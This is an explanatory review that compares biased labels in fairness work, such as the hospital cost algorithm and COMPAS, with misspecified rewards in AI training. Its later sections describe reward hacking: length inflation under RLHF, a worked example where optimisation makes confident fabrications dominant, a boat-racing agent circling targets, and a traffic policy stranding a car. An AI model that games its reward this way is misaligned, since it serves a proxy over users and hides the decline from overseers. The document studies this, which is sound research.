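# Proxy Target Error in Unfair Predictions and Misspecified Rewards

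## What do a biased label and a wrong reward have in common?

Proxy target error arises when a computer system learns from a measured stand-in for the thing people care about. Stand-ins are hard to avoid because often nobody has recorded the thing itself, such as how ill a patient is, whether a released defendant commits another crime, or whether an answer is any good. Researchers in algorithmic fairness encounter the problem in prediction models that carry the faults of past records into decisions about particular groups. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, encounter it in systems that learn to score well while serving people badly. The two fields mostly work separately, and it is an open question whether they are studying one statistical problem or two that look alike.

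American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one that affected millions of people. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, which is generally true. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients, and they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. An algorithm can predict cost very well and still fail to identify people who need extra help.

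The second case is a chatbot. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small language model to answer questions, using a score learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training raised the score, but it also raised the average length of an answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2 per cent of the gain in score remained. On two other datasets, about a quarter of the gain remained on one and half on the other. The researchers then rewarded length alone, up to a set limit. A simulated panel of judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained on the learned score. These results don't prove that the longer answers were worse, and Singhal and colleagues grant that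 length can carry information. But a score that rises mainly because answers get longer is a poor guide to whether they got better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, still give length as the recurring example of what goes wrong with learned scores.

### Target, proxy and error

The *target* is the quantity people care about. The *proxy* is the measured quantity they use in its place to train or judge a system. The *error*, written e, is the proxy minus the target. In the hospital example, the target is illness and the proxy is cost.

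In a prediction problem the proxy is a *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict from past cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the label, which makes the error e = Y − Y*. (Epidemiologists often use the two symbols the other way round.) The paper's examples include re-arrest as the label for reoffending and a supervisor's review as the label for job performance. The subtraction requires the label and the target to be on the same scale. If the label is a patient's cost and the target is illness, an analyst first has to convert the cost into the degree of illness it would ordinarily imply.

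A chatbot instead has a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each response. Lamparth and colleagues write R(x, y) for the true reward, which is what the response is really worth, and R̃(x, y) for the proxy reward used in training. The error is again a difference, e(x, y) = R̃(x, y) − R(x, y), which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the reward gap. People want a policy with a high average true reward over the prompts it receives and the responses it gives, but training raises the average of R̃.

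*Reward misspecification* is any difference between the reward a system trains on and the one its designers intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified only if it ranks responses in the wrong order. This narrower definition is reasonable, since a proxy that adds ten points to every response has a large error but does no harm. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that two rewards can rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies, because the gaps between scores determine how strongly training favours one response over another.

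Most proxy rewards for chatbots come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which has two stages. People, or other AI systems, compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each response a score in line with those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

exp(R̃(x, y₁)) / [exp(R̃(x, y₁)) + exp(R̃(x, y₂))],

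so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. In the second stage, training adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for straying too far from the policy it started with. *Reward hacking* is the case where a policy raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers the true one.

Medicine also uses proxies, and has a longer record of checking them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a *surrogate endpoint* as one used in a clinical trial as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure in weeks, whereas counting deaths takes years. US regulators grade surrogates as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, according to the evidence that an effect on the surrogate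 predicts a benefit to patients.

### Kinds of error

Whether an error does harm depends more on its pattern than on its size. *Random error* averages zero and is unrelated to anything else, while *systematic error* tends in one direction or grows with the true value. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, studied how such errors would affect a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which women who took iron ended up with haemoglobin 6.9 grams per litre higher than women on a placebo. They treated that difference as the true effect, simulated 50,000 smaller trials, and added different kinds of error to the blood test results.

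| Fault in the blood test | Average estimated effect (g/L) | Trials that miss the real effect | False alarms if iron does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | about 20% | 5% |
| Random scatter | 6.9 | 38% | 5% |
| Scatter, and every reading 5% high | 7.2 | 37% | 5% |
| Scatter, and readings 5% high in the iron group only | 13.3 | 0.1% | 48% |

Random error makes the trial less sensitive but leaves the average answer right. The jump comes in the last row. A reading 5 per cent too high adds roughly 6 g/L to a haemoglobin level in the 120s. If both groups have this error, it nearly cancels in the comparison, but if only the iron group has it, all of it is mistaken for an effect of iron. An error of the same fixed amount for everybody cancels completely, so a test that reads 5 g/L high in both groups still gives a difference of 6.9.

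Error is *differential* when its average differs between the things being compared, such as two groups, two policies or two arms of a trial. Otherwise it is non-differential. Suppose two groups of patients both have a true need of 10, but the label records 10 for one and 7 for the other. The label then shows a gap of 3 that doesn't exist. If it recorded 7 for both groups, it would understate need but show no gap between them. Similarly, if short and long answers are both truly worth 6 points, but a reward model gives short ones 6 and long ones 8, a policy that writes long answers will look two points better than an equally good policy that writes short ones.

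VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, state the condition a little differently, by holding the true value fixed. With A for the group and C for measured background factors, and with Y* as the target, their error is non-differential if

P(Y | A, Y*, C) = P(Y | Y*, C).

In other words, once we know the true value for a person, knowing their group doesn't help predict the measurement. The hospital's label fails this condition because race still helps predict the bills of equally ill patients. The two definitions can disagree. If a blood test reads 5 per cent high for everyone, VanderWeele and Li's condition holds, but the average error is about 0.35 g/L larger in the iron group, whose true values are higher on average.

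*Label bias* is systematic error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that under label bias, giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of the truth. By contrast, if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, more information generally improves predictions of both the label and the truth.

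### From Kerr to AI alignment

The comparison between these problems has roots in management studies. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updated a 1975 article that collected examples of incentives that reward the wrong behaviour. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they are underpaid but tend to keep quiet when they are overpaid, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The measure had a differential error because it recorded underpayments but mostly missed overpayments, and this led clerks to overpay.

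Kerr gives four causes, and only two concern measurement. Managers like simple numbers, and some parts of a job are easier to see than others. The other two causes are hypocrisy, where the rewarder is quietly getting what they wanted, and a concern for morality or equity that overrides efficiency. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to the word "folly". They argue that organisations often serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent may be how they manage it. So even in the original setting, some of the gap between A and B was not error.

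Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapt Kerr's title by changing "rewarding" to "predicting". They argue that algorithms that predict mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, through a mechanism that is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. Detection is hard because the usual check compares predictions with recorded labels, and those labels contain the error. The change of verb matters because the harm arises differently in the two cases. Kerr's clerks change what they do in response to the reward. In the hospital, harm can occur without anyone changing their behavior, because the error was in the cost records before anyone trained a model on them.

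Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) had made the link from the alignment side three years earlier, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a reward function to an employment contract, which can never spell out what a worker should do in every circumstance, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Their standard example is a boat-racing game in which a system rewarded for points learned to circle the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. They count an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, which makes problems of bias and fairness "fundamentally alignment problems". This definition is very wide, and they do not ask whether the two kinds of error behave alike.

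Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, put both problems under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in the same year as Kerr's article. Thomas and Uminsky cite Mullainathan and Obermeyer's earlier finding that the best predictors of a future stroke included accidental injuries, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. None of these causes strokes. The records showed who had received a diagnosis, so the model had identified people who use a lot of health care. Thomas and Uminsky mention reward hacking as a related issue but treat it somewhat separately, because it concerns an algorithm's internal behaviour, while their own cases involve both people and algorithms.

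Recent work has widened the category of alignment problems to include problems with data. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, cites Kerr and treats the arrest data behind predictive policing as a case of misaligned objectives, alongside reward hacking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use "alignment problem" for any gap between what people really want and the proxy a system learns from, including the choice of data. By that definition, a detector trained only on cows on grass has an alignment problem if it misses a cow on sand.

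### A weak claim and a strong one

All of these authors support the weak form of the claim, which is that both problems involve a proxy. This is true but not very useful, since nearly every measurement is a proxy for something. The strong form is that the same conditions on the error determine whether it causes harm in both problems, and that the same remedies work. If the strong form holds, fairness auditors and alignment researchers could share their tools. But it does not follow from the weak form, and the existing tools are not enough to show whether it is true. Guerdan and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude reinforcement learning and generative models from their framework for proxy labels.

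The strong form could fail in several ways, and random error is an obvious candidate for a counterexample. Random error doesn't bias a comparison of group averages, but training a policy selects for high scores, so it tends to favor responses whose error happens to be large and positive. If that alone can lower the true reward, then an error that is harmless when comparing group averages is harmful when training a policy.

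Errors may also move after an audit. An auditor checks a proxy on a fixed set of cases, the *audit distribution*. An optimised policy then produces its own responses, which create a new set of cases, the *policy-induced distribution*. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can distinguish a reward bias that developers have removed from one that has shifted to another feature. If label errors mostly stay where an auditor found them and reward errors do not, then conditions checked in advance will protect patients better than they protect chatbot users. The contrast is imperfect even in hospitals because, as Guerdan and colleagues note, enrolling in a programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health.

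A more practical test is whether the same kinds of repair work on both labels and rewards. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite work in which training on the true label, where one exists, reduced racial inequities and improved performance. The nearest equivalent for the chatbot is to take length out of the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A regular pattern of repairs that work on labels but fail on rewards would refute the strong form. This one result does not, because a length penalty is a much cruder repair than a better label.

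LaCroix argues that a system with a perfectly specified objective, and so no error in its proxy, can still be misaligned, either because nobody can monitor its outputs or because it serves one group's goals at another's expense. Such cases would limit how much of either field the strong form explains, but they would not refute it.

Clinical trial statisticians, working outside both fields, have worked out the conditions under which a proxy, or surrogate endpoint, is misleading. These include the case where a treatment improves a surrogate that tracks the outcome but still harms patients. If the same conditions also distinguish the labels that produce unfair predictions and the rewards that produce worse policies, that would be good evidence for the strong form, because the statisticians developed them without either problem in mind.

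## How does a biased label make predictions unfair?

The hospital algorithm predicts a patient's costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which cover age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. The developers left out race. Patients who score at or above the 97th percentile qualify automatically for a programme that offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. If a patient scores above the 55th percentile, the hospital asks their doctor to consider enrolling them. Health systems choose patients this way because they assume the sickest people will benefit most.

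### Equal costs, unequal health

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but this team had its inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later bills and medical records. They could therefore compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

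At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

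To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how large the disparity was, but a real algorithm might not correct it as fully, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the coming year, which nobody knows at enrolment.

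Yet the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether patients with equal scores had equal costs would have found little wrong.

The bias arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and the demands of work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust their doctors. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive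 care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Any accurate prediction of cost will reproduce the gap, so a better model trained on the same label would not have removed the bias.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The table shows the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest in the third of the data that the researchers had kept out of training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

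| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Nearly twice as many Black patients reached the top group when the label was chronic conditions instead of total cost. Predictions of total cost became somewhat less accurate, but predictions of avoidable costs, which the programme is best placed to reduce, stayed almost as accurate.

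Doctors corrected only a small part of the disparity. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test somewhat favoured the new label, however, because health counted in both.

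The better label is also a proxy, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure. A chronic condition usually enters the records only when somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9). If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the true gap in health was wider than the recorded one. The blood tests support the main finding because they don't depend on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who came in. Statisticians can also treat health as a hidden quantity that costs, diagnoses and tests all measure imperfectly, though this requires further assumptions. Enrolment could also have distorted the measures by improving some patients' health, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

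### Passing on the proxy, failing on the target

The check that the algorithm passed is a test of *calibration* across groups, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome. Write S for the score, A for the group, with b and w as the two groups, and E for an average. An algorithm passes on the label if, at every score s,

E[Y | S = s, A = b] = E[Y | S = s, A = w].

Since Y = Y* + e, this rearranges to

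E[Y* | s, b] − E[Y* | s, w] = E[e | s, w] − E[e | s, b].

So if an algorithm reproduces the label, any difference in average error between the groups becomes a difference in true need between people with the same score. Suppose again that the label is right for one group and 3 points too low for the other. A model that predicts this label perfectly will give a score of 7 both to a person in the first group whose need is 7 and to a person in the second group whose need is 10.

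The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Imagine that, among patients with the same risk score, 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have a recorded diagnosis of heart disease. If doctors catch every case in men but miss a quarter of the cases in women, 30 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women actually have the disease. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study labels whose errors depend only on the true answer and the group. They prove that if the groups have the same error rates, a score that is equally calibrated on the recorded labels is also equally calibrated on the true ones. If the error rates differ, the score is unequally calibrated on the true labels, except in special cases where the errors cancel.

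Correcting a model that fails a fairness test on a biased label can therefore make its predictions less fair. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a model to predict cost without race, using a synthetic copy of the hospital data. At the same score, White patients in this copy cost more than Black patients. An auditor might see this as a calibration problem and apply a standard remedy, adding race to the model. When the researchers did this, costs became roughly equal at each score, but the gap in chronic conditions grew, because the model could now predict Black patients' lower costs more accurately. The researchers assume that chronic conditions are an unbiased measure of health, so any bias in that measure would also affect their test.

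In simulations where the true outcome was known, a model trained on that outcome failed the fairness test when the test used a biased proxy. An auditor using such a proxy could therefore reject a fair model as well as approve an unfair one. When the proxy was unbiased but noisy, a real disparity looked smaller than it was. Passing the test on a very noisy label is therefore weak evidence of fairness, even when the noise affects both groups equally.

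The measured accuracy gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examined systems that outline objects in pictures, and deliberately corrupted some of the outlines used as labels. On celebrity photographs, raising the corruption setting from 50 to 75 per cent reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, but the gap against clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

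### How little error can overturn a finding

Researchers can't calculate the difference in error without knowing the target, but they can work out how large it would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for criminal risk scores, mainly COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, and the two standards conflict when groups have different rates of rearrest. However, both sides judged the scores against rearrest, whereas the target is reoffending.

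The difference between the two is hidden reoffenders, people who commit another crime but escape arrest. In the records, a high-risk COMPAS rating for such a person looks like a false alarm even though it was right, and a low-risk rating looks right even though it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues write α for the share of White defendants who are hidden reoffenders. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records include every Black reoffender, so α stands for the extra hidden offending among White defendants. They show that the method also works without the second assumption. For each value of α, they tried the most extreme ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders across the scores.

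COMPAS looks calibrated when reoffending is measured by rearrest. But some defendants reoffend without being rearrested. If these hidden reoffenders make up 4 per cent of White defendants (α = 0.04), COMPAS fails the calibration test under some distributions of them across the scores. At about 7 per cent, it fails under every distribution. A second test compares the groups at each of the ten score levels, and COMPAS fails it with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them have a score of 8. That concentration is unlikely, but 30 are enough even when the number at each level is capped at a tenth of the recorded reoffenders there.

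A biased label can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and when judged by arrests, it appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That disparity could disappear if 6.9 per cent of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. If many more had escaped, the score could be underestimating their risk. A court that lowered White offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias might then introduce a bias that wasn't there before.

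The disparities in error rates that ProPublica found were harder to explain away. For the two groups to reoffend equally often, α must be 0.12, and at that level the disparities were larger than the ones in the records for most distributions of the hidden reoffenders. This counts against the common view that the disparities simply reflected different rates of rearrest and would vanish if the groups reoffended at the same rate.

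These are mostly worst cases, so they leave open whether COMPAS is miscalibrated. Testing that with rearrest data requires some knowledge of who escapes arrest, and we know more about this for some crimes than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crime. But surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A calibration test on violent offences is therefore more trustworthy than one on drug offences. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extended this kind of analysis to more fairness measures and other forms of bias, and found that realistic errors often left a range of possible results too wide to be useful.

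### When more information makes predictions worse

To find out when extra information worsens predictions of the target, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare a simple model, which uses information X, with a fuller model that also uses extra information Z. Both predict the label as well as their information allows:

Ŷ_X = E[Y | X] and Ŷ_XZ = E[Y | X, Z].

Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' average squared errors on the target:

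E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y*)²] = G − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y* | X)],

where G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)].

If the result is positive, the fuller model predicts the target worse than the simple one. G is the amount by which the extra information improves predictions of the label, and it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the fuller model gives higher predictions to those whose true outcome is higher. If it doesn't, any improvement in predicting the label makes predictions of the target worse. Even a positive covariance must exceed half of G for the extra information to improve predictions of the target.

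A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single feature Z whose effect on the prediction is linear. Leaving Z out improves predictions of the target if

sign E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)].

Leaving Z out of the model helps if, once the model has taken X into account, Z goes up with the label but down with the target, or the other way round. It also helps if Z then predicts the label but has no relationship with the target. An analyst can calculate Z's relationship with the label from the data, but usually has to rely on outside knowledge or assumption for its relationship with the target.

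The main example is a model that predicts future arrests from past arrests, with or without neighbourhood as an input. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are many more police. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per crime. They are less likely to offend in future but may be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model then raises their predicted risk when it should lower it.

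Zanger-Tishler and colleagues modelled this story with linear equations in which policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past behaviour affects future behaviour equally strongly. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, its covariance given past arrests is about +0.31 with future arrests and about −0.06 with future behaviour. Because the signs are opposite, the corollary implies that neighbourhood should be left out.

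A short proof shows why independent random noise does not cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues take a label Y = Y* + S, where the noise S is unrelated to both X and Z. The fuller model then predicts

E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y* | X, Z] + E[S].

The noise shifts every prediction by the same constant, which is zero if the noise averages zero, so extra information helps as much as it would with true labels. Arrest records cannot satisfy this condition exactly, because police can miss an offence only where one occurred. But if police missed the same proportion of offences everywhere, the theorem implies that extra information would still help. The damage comes from errors that vary with the model's features, as missed offences do when policing differs between neighbourhoods.

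The effect also appears in the more realistic hospital data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 predictors. The other had only the 128 that measured current health, without past costs or demographic details. The researchers again used a proxy for need, counting patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with 128 predictors selected more high-need patients and more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect who gets care, but access to care should not help a patient get into a programme for the sickest.

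The theorem doesn't specify which features to drop. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried starting from the features experts consider relevant. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and added a bias that raised men's scores and lowered women's. One model used about 1,000 numbers that a language model produced to represent the text of each application. Another used 396 items that admissions staff thought important, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of references, and a third used both sets of features.

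The two models that included text representations predicted the biased scores better and the original scores worse. Those representations contained enough information to identify an applicant's gender almost perfectly, so the models could learn the bias. When the bias reached 2.5 points in each direction, on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants ranked by the model that used text representations alone. The share of women chosen by the model with 396 items stayed fairly stable. Islev and colleagues could measure these effects because they had created the error themselves, and real label bias may be less regular.

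In criminal justice, researchers usually have no true outcome to compare the label with. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending. They gave each person a probability of reoffending based on age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Leaving out the district improved the predictions if people from those districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Researchers cannot tell from arrest records alone which of these is true.

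## How does a misspecified reward make a policy worse?

A model that predicts arrests or hospital costs learns from existing records, while a chatbot trained on a reward learns from responses it writes itself. Training makes the high-scoring responses more common, so if the reward model overrates a few bad ones, they can become common even if they were rare at first.

### How training finds overrated responses

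Suppose out of every 1,000 responses a chatbot writes, 499 are good and worth 1 point, 499 are poor and worth −1, and 2 are confident fabrications worth −5. The reward model scores the good and poor responses correctly, but it was trained on almost no fabrications and gives each one +5. Its average error is only 0.02 points per response. Someone who checked 100 responses at random would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no fabrications.

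In each round of training, the chatbot writes some responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A fabrication gets the highest score available, so when the chatbot happens to write one, fabrications become a little more common. The algorithm then has more chances to reinforce them in later rounds.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a standard formula for where this loop ends if the algorithm works perfectly. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy π₀, the final policy is

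π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β R̃(x, y)),

where β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. In the example, the formula gives these results:

| Optimisation pressure β | Fabrications | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.2% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.45 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.68 | −4.53 |

A little training helps, because it mostly replaces poor responses with good ones. But the formula is exponential, so by β = 2 the ratio of fabrications to good responses is about 3,000 times what it was at the start. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see no sign of the problem.

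Real reward models have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that strong training pushes a policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that the reward model scores these responses mostly on superficial signs of quality.

### Almost any proxy can fail

One might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how rare such proxies are. Write J(π, R) for the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J(π, R̃) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

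J(π, R̃) < J(π′, R̃) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no two policies in the set being considered fit this description, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, the pair is hackable again. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half of the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and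 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The general proof also relies on randomness. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.

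Any other policy earns the same proxy reward as the coin-tossing robot at one value of p, and the same true reward at one value of p. If those values differ, then with p halfway between them, the robot beats the other policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair of rewards hackable after all. So the two values of p must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

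Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose each action at random. Over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This remains true when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered. If the set of policies is finite, however, other unhackable pairs always exist.

A language model chooses its words at random, so the theorem suggests that practically every reward model is hackable. But under the definition, a proxy is hackable even if it misorders only policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

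### The first systematic experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They sorted the proxies into three kinds and trained neural networks of increasing size on each proxy.

| Kind of misspecification | Example | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
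|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: a measure taken over too small an area | Speed recorded only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but meant the people in the stopped car never got to work.

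These failures happened even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks. Whether the insulin result counts as a failure also depends on the choice of target. Pan and colleagues used medical risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. A researcher who chose health as the target would count the same result as a success.

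Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold-standard model. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the score that the gold-standard model gave the chatbot's responses.

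They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become, and averages it over the new policy's responses. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, they found that the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for *best-of-n sampling*, where the chatbot writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
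- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the chatbot could move further before its gold score fell. A KL penalty in training had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

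They also worked out what random error alone would do. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

E[R | R̃ = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R̃]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e)).

If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. Selecting high scores therefore improves the true reward less than the scores suggest, but never makes it fall. So this kind of random error is harmless in training, as it is when comparing group averages. Gao and colleagues accept that noise with a different distribution could cause a fall, but they attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

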